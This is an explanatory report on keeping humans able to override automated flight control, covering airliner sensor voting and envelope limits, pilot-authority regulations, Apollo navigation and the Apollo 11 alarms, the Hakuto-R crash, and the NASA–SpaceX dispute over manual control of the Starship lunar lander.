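# Human override of automated flight control: the case for a human aboard, and its weak points

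## The argument for a human aboard, and how flight computers decide what to believe

Human override of automated flight control is the practice of keeping people aboard an aircraft or spacecraft that can fly itself, with the authority and the controls to stop, replace or overpower the automation. On airliners, computers fly most of the trip while two pilots monitor them, and either pilot can take over by pressing a button under the thumb. The reasons for this arrangement include legal responsibility and public unease about an empty cockpit. Another reason is that a computer can produce an output that passes all its internal checks but makes no sense, and a person aboard would notice.

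An accident at Amsterdam in February 2009 began with a false reading that was treated as valid. A Boeing 737-800 was on approach, a little under 2,000 feet up, when one of its radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio echo from the ground, began to give a height of minus 8 feet. The automatic thrust system then cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The crew were the safeguard against such a fault, but according to SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety, they failed to notice the idle thrust and then mismanaged a last-minute recovery.

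So absurd outputs do occur, and having people aboard does not guarantee that anyone catches them. In this report, *valid* data are data that have passed the computer's own checks and that the computer therefore uses, though they can still be false. A *reasonableness judgement* is a decision about whether an output makes sense given everything else the crew know about the flight, whether or not the computer has marked it valid.

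### The layers of flight automation

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA memorandum proposing a design philosophy for cockpits, describes flying as three nested control loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft's attitude steady, meaning how far the nose points up or down and how far the wings are banked. The middle one holds a heading, an altitude or a speed. The outermost follows a route.

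The autopilot moves the control surfaces in place of the pilot. The one on Wiley Post's solo flight round the world in 1933 held pitch, roll and yaw and little else. Later models could hold a heading and an altitude, then follow radio beams down to a runway. A modern autopilot has many modes, which are settings that determine what the automation controls and towards what target, such as "hold 10,000 feet". A panel called the flight mode annunciator, or mode display, shows the crew which modes are active.

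Automatic thrust sets engine power, often to hold a chosen speed. On the Airbus A320, the thrust levers stay still as the power changes, so the pilots have to read the power off a screen. On some other aircraft the levers move, and pilots can feel the change by resting a hand on them.

The crew enter a route into the flight management computer, which works out the path and speeds and sends targets to the autopilot and the automatic thrust. Billings called the usual arrangement "management by exception", in which the system carries out the whole programmed flight unless a pilot objects. He leaned toward "management by consent", in which the automation must wait for a pilot's approval before each new phase, though he worried that pilots would come to give it by reflex.

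Fly-by-wire is a separate layer of automation that stays on when the pilot disconnects the autopilot with the thumb button. In an older aircraft, mechanical or hydraulic links connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. The controls in a fly-by-wire aircraft send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces, so a pilot flying "by hand" is still flying through software.

That software can include envelope protection, which restricts or counters commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. The most important limit is on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. A stall can happen at any aircraft attitude.

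Manufacturers have disagreed about whether a pilot should be able to exceed these limits. Airbus gave the A320 hard limits. Billings writes that its pilots cannot exceed set values of bank, pitch or angle of attack unless they turn off parts of the flight control computers or fly below the values at which the protection cuts out. McDonnell Douglas gave the MD-11 soft limits, which pilots can exceed by applying extra force to the controls. Boeing also chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, which was still being designed when Billings wrote. Its controls get heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

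Hard and soft limits each have a decent case. A hard limit lets a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside pull all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge where the stall is. A soft limit lets a pilot in a freak emergency overstress the aircraft to save it. Billings tended to be wary of hard limits because they put designers "in the position of ultimate command", but he conceded that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence either way. Neither side focused on false data, which change the debate because a hard limit that relies on a false angle of attack can push the nose down when the pilot is right to hold it up.

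### How a computer accepts a number

An angle-of-attack vane is a small weathervane on the side of the fuselage. Before its reading can move any part of the aircraft, it typically goes through steps like these, though the details vary by aircraft and function.

1. The sensor unit tests itself and attaches a status flag to each number: normal, failed, or no data. The receiving computer discards numbers that carry a failure flag.
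2. The computer checks the range. A vane that can turn only so far cannot correctly give 200 degrees.
3. It checks the rate of change. A real angle of attack does not jump 40 degrees in a twentieth of a second.
4. It compares the number with the same quantity from other sources, commonly three in all. If one source differs from the rest by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer stops using it.
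5. It selects a value to use. A common choice is the median, the middle one of the three.

Suppose the three vanes give 2.1, 2.3 and 38.0 degrees. (These numbers, and the thresholds that follow, are illustrative.) The third vane has a fault, but its reading rose slowly enough to pass the rate check, and 38 degrees is within the range a vane can reach. The average of the three is 14.1 degrees, close to the angle at which many wings stall, and software that used it might lower the nose of an aircraft in ordinary flight. The median is 2.3 degrees, and the bad reading affects it only by changing which of the two good readings is in the middle. The third source is 35.7 degrees from the median. If the comparison step allows a difference of 3 degrees for one second, the computer drops that source a second later and continues with the other two.

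Voting works well against a single fault but badly when two sources share an error. It measures agreement, which is a good proxy for truth only as long as the sources fail independently. Suppose the true angle is 12 degrees, but ice holds two of the vanes near their old position, and the readings are 2.1, 2.2 and 12.0. The median is 2.2, so the comparison step rejects the third vane, the only accurate one, and the two frozen vanes remain valid.

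Sometimes all the inputs agree but are wrong, so voting cannot catch the error. An instrument landing system guides aircraft down to a runway with radio beams, but its antenna also produces false beams at steeper angles than the proper one. SKYbrary lists a 2012 case at Paris in which an Airbus A340's automation captured a false beam, and the crew became confused and nearly lost control of the aircraft. More receivers would not have helped, since each would have picked up the same signal. Errors in typed entries can also go undetected, because some of the devices on which crews enter data make no consistency check. SKYbrary warns that when a device accepts an entry, pilots become falsely confident that the entry must be right.

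A brief spike gets through in another way, during the delay before the comparison step rejects a source. The delay is needed because working sensors can disagree for moments at a time, in turbulence for instance, and the source still counts as valid until the delay ends. This does no harm with pure median selection, but not every design uses the median for everything. *In-flight upset*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a 2008 Airbus A330 accident, explains that the aircraft's flight control computers checked three angle-of-attack values against each other but normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed greatly from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

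This example, again with made-up angles, shows how that rule handles two spikes. The true angle is 2 degrees. At time zero the first source jumps to 40 degrees for an instant, and the computers keep using the remembered value of 2. The spike ends too quickly for them to reject the source. The hold runs out at 1.2 seconds, just as a second spike arrives. The computers average 40 and 2 and use the result, 21 degrees, in the flight control calculation as a valid angle of attack.

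Airbus later fixed the flaw after it had appeared in flight, as happens with most such flaws. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that the revised software dropped the 1.2-second memory and added a check for oscillation in each source.

### Who has the last word

Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations defines the pilot's authority. The current text, in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for, and the final authority on, the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the code to the extent the emergency requires.

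*Pilot in command (PIC)*, a reference article, quotes the international rule in Annex 2 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. The rule gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". It also makes the pilot responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", which includes when the autopilot is flying. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the wording on final authority as European law.

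A pilot's authority to override automation is not much use without a way to switch the automation off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote Section 25.1329, its rule on these systems in large aeroplanes, in 2006. The eCFR's text of the section, *Flight guidance system*, requires that each pilot be able to disengage the autopilot quickly with a control on the control wheel, and the automatic thrust with one on the thrust levers. Neither system may create a potential hazard when the crew overpower it by force. The aircraft must also show the current mode by some means other than the position of a selector switch.

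*SE032*, an industry safety enhancement on autopilot design, asks for more than a harmless tussle: the autopilot should yield to significant manual force.

Section 25.1302 is broader and covers the equipment the crew use in flying. The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires that this equipment behave predictably and unambiguously, and that its design let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make. This last requirement excludes errors of manual flying skill, malicious or reckless acts, and acts under duress. The European counterpart, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, covers the same ground by assuming that the crew act in good faith.

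Section 25.1329 covers the autopilot and automatic thrust, and the disengagement buttons it requires don't remove hard envelope limits. A captain can therefore have final authority over an aircraft that will not bank past a certain angle. Paragraph (g) says the flight guidance system may not create hazardous deviations in the flight path, even when it malfunctions, but it assumes "that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". Because the certification standard assumes the pilot will notice the problem, it can't be used as evidence that the pilot will.

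### Five premises

With the machinery laid out, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Some false outputs pass every check.
2. The person aboard has evidence that is independent of the false data.
3. The person notices in time.
4. The controls allow the override.
5. False overrides (human overrides of automation that was right) do less harm than the rescues do good.

The first point is sound but limited. An engineer might reply that anyone who can describe an absurdity can also program a check for it. Software could compare the radio altimeter with the barometric one and reject a reading of minus 8 feet. That reply works for any particular example, so the case for a person has to rest on absurdities nobody described beforehand.

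Billings argues for a human aboard because aircraft and their computers sometimes fail in unpredictable ways, and people are good at picking signals out of noise, reasoning under uncertainty and working by analogy when experience does not cover the problem. From this he derives several principles. The human must be in command, and to command, the human must be involved. Being involved requires being informed and able to monitor the automation. The automation must therefore be predictable, since nobody can spot a departure from normal behaviour without knowing what normal is. He adds that the automation should monitor the pilot as well.

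His examples, which include the fuselage failure on an Aloha Airlines 737 in 1988 and the engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, show crews coping with broken aircraft. That is a strong reason to want a crew, but it is slightly different from the argument about absurd outputs, because it is no evidence that a crew will spot a false number in a healthy aircraft. His remarks on what computers cannot do date from 1991 and carry less weight than his remarks on unforeseen failure.

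The second premise, that pilots have independent evidence, often holds. According to an undated Flight International editorial on FlightGlobal, every airliner has standby instruments with their own sensors and power, separate from those that feed the computers. Pilots can also look out of the window, feel the aircraft move and recall how much fuel should be left. In cloud or at night, they have fewer of these sources. Two displays that use the same sensor count as one piece of evidence.

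The classic objection is to the third premise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Its central irony is that designers who replace operators because they are unreliable still leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge argues that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Making people write down the readings does not fix this, because they can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the problem is beyond control. A person who then has to take over quickly has little information and skills that have faded from lack of use.

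Her second complaint is more logical. The computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person therefore cannot check its working in real time, and can only judge at some higher level whether the result is "acceptable". She concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule it.

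This complaint is weaker than it seems, because a pilot does not need to out-compute the automatic thrust system to know that an aircraft at 2,000 feet is not below the ground. Judging whether a result is reasonable is a different and easier task than calculating it. However, this reply covers only gross errors, since nobody can tell by common sense that a descent path is half a degree too steep. It also doesn't address vigilance, which seems the more serious of the two objections for aviation, because a pilot still has to think to make even an easy judgement.

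*Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) collected comments from a survey of 273 pilots at a major airline. Many described deliberately mistrusting the automation, and one treated it "like a bad copilot" whenever it changed modes. Some checked waypoint times and fuel burn by traditional methods to see whether the computed figures were reasonable. These habits are self-reported, and there is no count of the errors they caught. The Flight International editorial is more pessimistic, arguing that most captains would correct a first officer's mistake but few seem willing to act as decisively against a computer.

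The fourth premise holds by regulation for autopilots and automatic thrust, but it holds for hard envelope limits only if the crew can find and use a way to shut the protection off.

On the fifth point, a crew that can stop the automation from making a mistake can also make one itself, and some crews have. Billings mentions an accident at Los Angeles in which an automatic system correctly dealt with a failing engine on a commuter aircraft, and the pilots then shut down the remaining good one. He also reports two cases in which pilots of twin-engine airliners cut off the fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, believing that they were working the switches for the electronic engine controls.

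### The break-even condition

A little arithmetic shows how much the fifth premise demands. Let *p* be the fraction of flights on which the automation goes wrong badly enough to cause an accident if nobody acts. Let *d* be the fraction of those flights that the crew rescue. On the remaining flights, a fraction 1 − *p* of the total, the automation is fine, and *f* is the fraction of these on which the crew override it anyway and cause an accident. If the accidents are equally bad, the power to override helps only when

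*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *d* is 0.5. In ten million flights, the automation fails on 100, and the crews save 50 of those. On the other 9,999,900, the crews should leave the automation alone. If they wreck more than 50 of these flights by overriding it, passengers would have been safer without the override. So *f* has to stay below about 5 in a million.

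Human override reduces accidents only if it prevents more of them than it causes. A pilot can be very good at recognising faulty automation and still fail this test, because automation works correctly far more often than it fails, which gives the pilot many more chances to override it wrongly.

Better automation tightens the limit. If *p* falls tenfold and the crew stay just as good, they have a tenth as many flights to rescue and practically the same number to spoil. Bainbridge argues that the crew will also get worse, because rarer failures mean less practice and less attention.

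| Automation fails on (*p*) | Crew rescue (*d*) | *f* must stay below about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 50% | 5 in a million |
| 1 flight in a million | 50% | 0.5 in a million |
| 1 flight in a million | 10% | 0.1 in a million |

Real faults can be rarer still. The gap in the A330's software led to a nose-down command in only one known occurrence in over 28 million flight hours, according to the ATSB text in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. That is the rate for one gap in one aircraft family, but *p* has to combine the rates for all gaps, including those nobody has found yet.

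The condition is also stricter than necessary if a typical rescue prevents more harm than a typical damaging override causes. If it prevents ten times as much, the limit on *f* is ten times looser. Many false overrides lead only to a second approach and a late arrival, and these should not count toward *f*. However, the formula omits flights on which everyone would have survived an automation fault but the crew's response made it fatal.

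Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. This fits the bottom row of the table. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on *d* and *f*, which are hard to measure because investigators examine cases where a crew caused an accident on a flight that was going well, but there may be no record of a crew disconnecting a misbehaving autopilot.

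## Landing on the Moon: Apollo's navigators and the Starship dispute

The engineers who designed Apollo's guidance system had to decide how much of a Moon flight to leave to the crew. David Hoag, technical director of the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rejected two extremes in *Apollo Guidance and Navigation*, a paper from the early 1960s. At one extreme, automatic equipment would carry the astronaut to the Moon "wrapped and bundled" and bring him home like any other inert payload. At the other, the crew would get a rocket, a control stick, a big window and some charts.

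The manual version was impractical because the rockets of the time had little fuel to spare, so the spacecraft had to follow an efficient path that nobody could fly by eye. The objection to the automatic version is weaker. Hoag cites the Mercury flights, the first American ones with people aboard, as evidence that astronauts help, but doesn't elaborate. His compromise gives the navigator "complete choice and control" over the system. The navigator uses his own senses and judgement where they are better, and machinery for whatever people can't do or are too stressed to do.

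### Sightings and approvals

In this plan the astronaut measured the angle between a star and a landmark on the Earth or the Moon. If **r** is the spacecraft's position, **p** is the landmark's position and **s** is a unit vector pointing at the star, the angle θ satisfies

cos θ = **s** · (**p** − **r**) / |**p** − **r**|

All the positions that fit one measurement form a cone with its tip at the landmark. A second star, measured against the same landmark, gives a second cone, and the spacecraft is on a line where the two cross. A third sighting, say of a star against the edge of the Moon, locates the spacecraft on that line. The three cones can cross at four points, but Hoag expected the crew to discard the wrong ones easily.

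To take a sighting, the astronaut turned the spacecraft until the landmark was inside the sextant's field of view, which was only 1.8 degrees wide. He found the star with a second telescope that had a much wider view. Since he could set the expected angle in advance, he could expect the right star to appear at a known place on the telescope's scale, with familiar stars around it. That gave him a chance to catch a mistake before it reached the computer. Then he moved the star's image onto the landmark and pressed the "mark" button, and the computer recorded the angle and the time.

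Hoag expected sightings to be accurate to 10 seconds of arc, which is an error of about 10 kilometres at a distance of 200,000 kilometres. The sightings were 15 minutes to several hours apart, so the cones belonged to different positions along the path. The computer therefore carried forward an estimate of position and velocity, six numbers in total, and of how uncertain they were. Each sighting improved all six. A normal flight would need about 40 sightings each way and about three course corrections. The computer could also use tracking data from the ground, and by the time Apollo flew, this was the main source, with the sextant as backup.

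The astronaut gave orders on a keyboard by pairing a code for a verb with a code for a noun, such as "display" and "velocity". If a pair made no sense, the computer rejected it and lit an error light. Otherwise, it displayed the entry and acted on it only after the astronaut pressed "enter". When the computer needed data or had an alarm to report, it flashed the codes until he responded.

These checks could not catch a command that was valid but unintended. On the way back from the Moon in December 1968, Jim Lovell of Apollo 8 meant to enter the number of a star but selected a program instead. The computer started a launch-pad routine and lost its record of which way the spacecraft was pointing. Lovell used the stars to work out the direction again.

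The flight software also checked new sightings. If a sighting would change the estimated position or velocity by more than a preset amount, the computer displayed the size of the change before applying it, and the astronaut accepted or rejected it. A navigator who had marked the wrong star could thus catch the mistake and reject the sighting. The crew didn't have to approve every small correction, which they would soon have done without looking, but the computer gave no warning of errors below the limit.

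### A rendezvous that people could check

After a landing, the lunar module had to fly back up to the command module in lunar orbit, either directly or by way of intermediate orbits. The direct route was quicker, but it could need large manoeuvres and end in a fast approach. The indirect route took hours, but NASA preferred it early on because its managers didn't yet trust the Apollo system and wanted to limit the harm from a single bad engine burn. Once they did trust the system, they kept the indirect route, mainly because the final approach was always the same and crews could train for it.

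The lunar module first entered an orbit between 9 and 45 miles up, while the command module orbited at 60 miles. Two more manoeuvres put the lunar module on a path that stayed about 15 miles below the command module. A lower orbit is faster, so the lunar module caught up, and its crew saw the command module climb higher above the horizon. The command module might be 9 degrees above the horizon after the second manoeuvre and would reach 27 degrees about 40 minutes later, when the intercept burn was due.

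Errors in the path therefore affected how this one angle changed over time. If we ignore the curve of the orbits, the angle is 27 degrees when a spacecraft is 15 miles below its target and about 29 miles behind it. If the spacecraft were only 12 miles below, the angle at that distance would be 22 degrees. A crew with a chart and a clock could notice that difference without repeating any of the computer's work.

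The planners chose 27 degrees to give the crew a backup if the computer failed. At that angle, the thrust for the intercept burn pointed almost straight along the line of sight, so the crew could aim the lunar module at the command module and fire the engine. They could also estimate the size of the burn with a simple rule, since in feet per second it was nearly twice the height gap in miles. A gap of 15 miles called for a little under 30 feet per second, so anyone who knew the rule would distrust a display of 300.

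The crew had other solutions to compare. The command module's computer worked out mirror-image manoeuvres in case that vehicle had to rescue the lunar module. The lunar module carried a second, simpler guidance computer for aborts, the crew had printed charts, and Houston did its own calculations. However, the abort computer normally got its starting position from the lunar module's main computer, so agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it seemed.

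Even when the ground calculated a manoeuvre, the crew could look at it first. Houston sent the figures through an intermediate program that displayed them, although it could have sent them straight to the program that fired the engine. If the crew lost the radio, they could use the same intermediate program to enter a simple manoeuvre themselves.

An emergency return to Earth without radio contact involved two calculations. The computer first quickly calculated a rough path, ignoring the smaller pulls of gravity, and displayed the landing place, speed change and travel time. If the astronaut was satisfied, he asked for a precise solution. On a long trip home the two results could differ considerably, so the crew had to check the new figures before accepting them. The rough answer was a good check for a mistyped ignition time, but not for a subtle fault in the precise calculation.

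Bainbridge objected that a person cannot check a computer that was installed because it calculates better than people do. Apollo's planners avoided much of this problem by choosing manoeuvres whose correct answers were easy to recognise, although this added hours to the flight. They had also planned a program to find a faster rendezvous in an emergency. Such a rendezvous could burn more fuel and was harder to monitor, and they dropped the program as they grew more confident in the rest of the system.

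### The alarms on Apollo 11

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin began their descent in the lunar module *Eagle* on 20 July 1969, from about 50,000 feet. They flew face down at first, and Armstrong timed landmarks as they passed a scale on his window. The landmarks came by two or three seconds early. *Eagle* was travelling about a mile a second, so he told Houston that they would probably land long, and they did, by about four miles. His timing had revealed an error in the computer's position estimate, even though the estimate was valid data.

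*Eagle* then rolled over so that its landing radar faced the ground. The radar's altitude differed from the computer's estimate by 2,900 feet. The computer did not use the radar's altitude until the crew told it to, and Aldrin had put the difference on the display so that he and Houston could judge it. While he was looking at it, the computer raised a 1202 alarm.

Armstrong asked Houston for a reading on the alarm. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, had to decide whether to continue, and he relied on Jack Garman, an engineer in a back room who had a handwritten list of the alarm codes. Garman had the list because of a simulation earlier that month, when Bales had called for an abort over a similar alarm and a review had found the abort unnecessary. This time Bales and Garman judged that the landing could continue as long as the alarm did not become continuous and the guidance still looked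 good. Charlie Duke relayed the "go" to the crew within half a minute.

The code meant that the computer had run out of room for new jobs because old ones were not finishing on time. Engineers later traced the overload to the rendezvous radar, which the crew had left on in case they had to return to orbit quickly. A mismatch between the radar's electronics and the computer's produced a stream of meaningless counts, and handling them took more than a tenth of the computer's time.

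Hoag's paper already describes a computer that runs several programs in order of priority. By 1969 the software could also restart itself. When the computer ran out of room, the software cleared the job list and resumed the essential jobs from saved points, so steering and engine control continued. Aldrin's display of the altitude difference was one of the jobs that dropped out. He noticed that the alarm seemed to come up when he asked for that display, and Houston offered to monitor the number for him. More alarms followed at lower altitudes, including a related one, 1201, and the controllers gave the same answer.

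The alarms were genuine, but the computer was handling the overload, and the right thing for the people to do was to leave it alone. People often tell this instead as a story about human judgement saving a landing from a computer. An abort would have been a false override, and it would have required an engine burn close to the Moon that no crew had ever had to do for real. The practice abort a couple of weeks earlier was the main reason it did not happen. The restart design also weakens the claim that only a person can deal with an unforeseen problem. MIT's programmers had not foreseen the radar fault, but they had decided in advance what the computer should keep doing if anything overloaded it.

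Armstrong said afterwards that the alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cockpit when they would otherwise have been studying the landing area. In the next phase the computer displayed an angle, and by looking through the matching mark on his window he could see that it was taking him to a field of boulders beside a large crater. At about 600 feet he switched to manual control of the spacecraft's tilt, slowed the descent and flew over the crater to smoother ground. *Eagle* touched down just after Houston called 30 seconds of fuel.

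Much of the landing stayed automatic. When Armstrong moved the stick, the computer fired the thrusters to turn the spacecraft at the rate he commanded, and when he let go, the computer held the attitude. He set the rate of descent with a switch, each click changing it by one foot per second, and the computer adjusted the throttle to match. It also kept calculating altitude and speed for Aldrin to read out. In the previous section's terms, this was a fly-by-wire landing in which Armstrong took over the choice of where to go.

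He also didn't catch a false number at that point. The computer was flying accurately to an unsuitable spot, and it had no sensor that could detect the problem. This was a good argument for having someone aboard, at least in 1969, before landers could scan the ground for hazards. The landmark timings come closer to supporting the separate argument about absurd outputs.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its uncrewed Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft near the Moon's Atlas crater. During the descent, the lander crossed a crater rim and the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres. The altitude sensor measured the drop correctly, but its reading differed from the software's own altitude estimate by more than the software allowed for. The software classified the sensor as faulty and stopped using it. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was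 still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly under engine power until it ran out of fuel and fell.

Apollo 11's crew also faced an altitude reading that disagreed with the computer, though by less than a third as much as on Hakuto-R. Hakuto-R's software had to resolve the disagreement without human input and rejected the sensor's reading, whereas Apollo's left that decision to people.

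A common rule for this kind of filter is to reject a reading *z* if it is too far from the predicted value *ẑ*:

reject if |*z* − *ẑ*| > *g*

Suppose, for illustration, that the limit *g* is 500 metres. As the lander crosses the rim, the sensor reading and the prediction move 3,000 metres apart, and the software rejects the reading. With no reading to correct it, the next prediction is also about 3,000 metres out, so the software rejects the next reading too. Because the rule treats any large disagreement as a sensor fault, once the estimate is badly wrong the software keeps rejecting the readings that would correct it.

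One fix would be for the software to keep monitoring the rejected sensor. If the sensor's readings stayed consistent with one another and with the measured rate of descent for ten seconds, the software could flag its altitude estimate as possibly wrong. But a sensor with a constant error of 3 kilometres would also pass that test, and using its readings again could wreck a lander whose estimate had been right. A terrain map would be better because it would show a cliff where the reading jumped. ispace said that it had changed the landing site after the main design review and that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach.

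Someone aboard with a window would have known that the lander was not on the ground, because the error was large and the view did not depend on the lander's estimate. Controllers on Earth were less than two seconds away by radio, but they would have needed a display of the rejected readings and a way to restore them. This lander needed a better filter, tested over the right terrain. Nobody would put a person on a small cargo lander to guard against a bad altimeter setting, and keeping that person alive would have cost far more than the mission itself.

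Still, the failure is a fair example of why people worry about relying on filters. The check worked as its designers intended, but in a case they had not thought about. ispace changed the check, but lost its second lander in June 2025, when a laser rangefinder produced usable altitudes too late for the lander to slow down.

### NASA's requirement for manual control

A spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts needs human-rating, the agency's certification that it is fit to carry people. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass automation and control the spacecraft directly. The crew must be able to control both its attitude and its flight path. The only general exception is the early climb through the Earth's atmosphere, up to about 100,000 feet, where the limits on the vehicle can be so tight that a pilot could only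 follow the computer's guidance. The requirement also doesn't apply when there is nothing to control, such as during descent under a parachute.

The explanation attached to the rule is stricter than the rule itself. Ideally, the crew would have a flight control system independent of whatever had failed. At minimum, they must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command any path the vehicle can fly. Letting them choose among options offered by the guidance is "not a valid implementation of manual control", so a touchscreen with three alternative landing sites would fail. Armstrong's arrangement would probably meet the minimum because he bypassed the guidance, though he still flew through the computer.

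The standard also requires that the spacecraft handle well. When its flight controls have no faults, it must score in the top three grades of the Cooper-Harper scale, a ten-point scale on which test pilots rate how easy a vehicle is to fly. The crew must have displays, video, windows or other instruments good enough to fly by, and NASA must verify this in a cockpit setting. These provisions bear on the second premise of the argument for a human aboard, that the person has independent evidence, because manual controls would be of little use without a view.

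Part of NASA's reasoning closely resembles the argument about absurd outputs. NASA concedes that it is very hard to prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour, in which it includes erroneous outputs, so the spacecraft must have a way to limit the damage. A separate clause lets the crew override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, but only when switching to manual control won't itself cause a catastrophe. During a launch from Earth, the spacecraft must be able to start an abort automatically, because the crew may not have time to do it.

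### What NASA and SpaceX disagree about

SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship vehicle, and Blue Origin's is called Blue Moon. On 10 March 2026 NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, published report IG-26-004 on the two contracts. The news site ArcaMax quotes the report's finding that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the company is "meeting the intent of the Agency's manual control requirement".

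*NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, an article from SpacePolicyOnline, adds that NASA's own tracking showed the risk getting worse. The auditors were concerned about timing, because a design becomes expensive to change at the critical design review. If NASA and SpaceX had no solution by then, the project might "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or face late redesign and delay. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement.

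NASA's case for manual control rests on crew survival. The audit, in the passage ArcaMax quotes, calls it part of an essential crew survival strategy. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface.

The audit also notes, according to The Space Review, that all six crewed Apollo landings used the backup manual controls. The count is correct, but it doesn't mean that the pilots rescued six landings. Apollo commanders trained to fly the last stretch themselves, in a mode where the computer still worked the throttle, and none of them let the fully automatic mode finish a landing. The landings show that people can land on the Moon this way, but they are little evidence of how often the automatic mode would have crashed. In Apollo 11's case, it probably would have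 brought the lander down among boulders.

More recent experience is mixed in the same way. In June 2024 Butch Wilmore took manual control of Boeing's Starliner near the International Space Station after several of its thrusters had dropped out. As with the aircraft in Billings's examples, the problem was a broken vehicle rather than a false output that a person recognized.

SpaceX's reasons are harder to set out fairly. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) reports that NASA and both companies had been largely silent about their work on the landers. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026), an Italian trade-press report, says the company wants to rely almost entirely on automatic guidance, but gives no argument from SpaceX itself.

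Some of the case for automatic landing is easy to guess. SpaceX has landed hundreds of Falcon 9 boosters with nobody aboard. Starship is also hard to land by eye, because it stands 171 feet tall, compared with 23 feet for Apollo's lunar module, and the crew sit near the top. According to the audit, it could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole. If the margin for sideways speed at touchdown is small, a pilot could easily use it up. But Falcon boosters land on prepared pads with satellite navigation and good maps, and Hakuto-R shows that unexpected terrain can make automatic landing software fail.

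SpaceX also has a precedent in Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the space station, for which NASA granted a waiver on manual control. Lega Nerd recalls that the two argued over that capsule as well, with SpaceX wanting only touchscreens and NASA wanting more direct control. They settled on manual commands built into the touchscreens, and Doug Hurley flew the capsule that way on its first crewed mission in 2020, so Dragon had some manual control despite the waiver. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports the auditors' answer that Dragon had flown cargo for years before it carried people, while Starship will have no comparable record in lunar flight.

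This seems the better argument, because it bears on the break-even condition from the previous section. A new lunar lander lacks an airliner's safety record, so the limit on false overrides is looser. According to a summary of the audit on the trade website New Space Economy, NASA accepts up to a 1 in 40 chance of losing a crew during lunar operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the automation causes a fatal landing 1 time in 100 and that crews could rescue half of those landings. Overriding then helps as long as crews wreck fewer than about 1 in 200 of the landings that were going well, compared with about 1 in 200,000 in the airline example.

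It is hard to prove that anyone has met even the looser limit. All six Apollo landings succeeded, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, six successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 40 per cent. NASA would have to estimate the rate by having astronauts fly simulators, and the result would depend on how accurately the simulators modelled the real vehicle. A manual mode that meets the letter of the requirement but handles badly might do more harm than good, which is presumably why the standard grades handling.

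Blue Origin had not made its key decisions on manual control when the auditors wrote their report. Its lander is 53 feet tall, much shorter than Starship, but height alone does not settle the question of manual control. According to New Space Economy, NASA has lent specialists to help the lander companies with several problems, including manual control. According to the same summary, the auditors wanted NASA to draw on the lessons of the Dragon waiver before certifying a lander.

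NASA had changed the flight plan shortly before the audit came out. Artemis III, once planned as the program's first landing, is now a test in Earth orbit planned for 2027, and Artemis IV is to land in 2028. The change gives engineers some extra time to settle the dispute over crew control. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described NASA and SpaceX as disagreeing over whether the crew could override the automation during descent as the requirement intends. SpaceX's design review was then due in August, according to New Space Economy's summary, and neither side seems to have announced a settlement since.

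The pressure to finish has not eased, and *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026), an agency article of 23 October, still gave 2028 as the target. *NASA'S Human Landing System*, a set of slides by Creech, the programme's manager, lists crew-in-the-loop testing, which puts people at the controls of test equipment, among SpaceX's work so far. The slides also show an uncrewed demonstration mission for each company. If those succeed, the automatic landing systems will have flown at the Moon before anyone depends on them, but uncrewed missions can't show how well a crew would take over.

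## False data marked valid: Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

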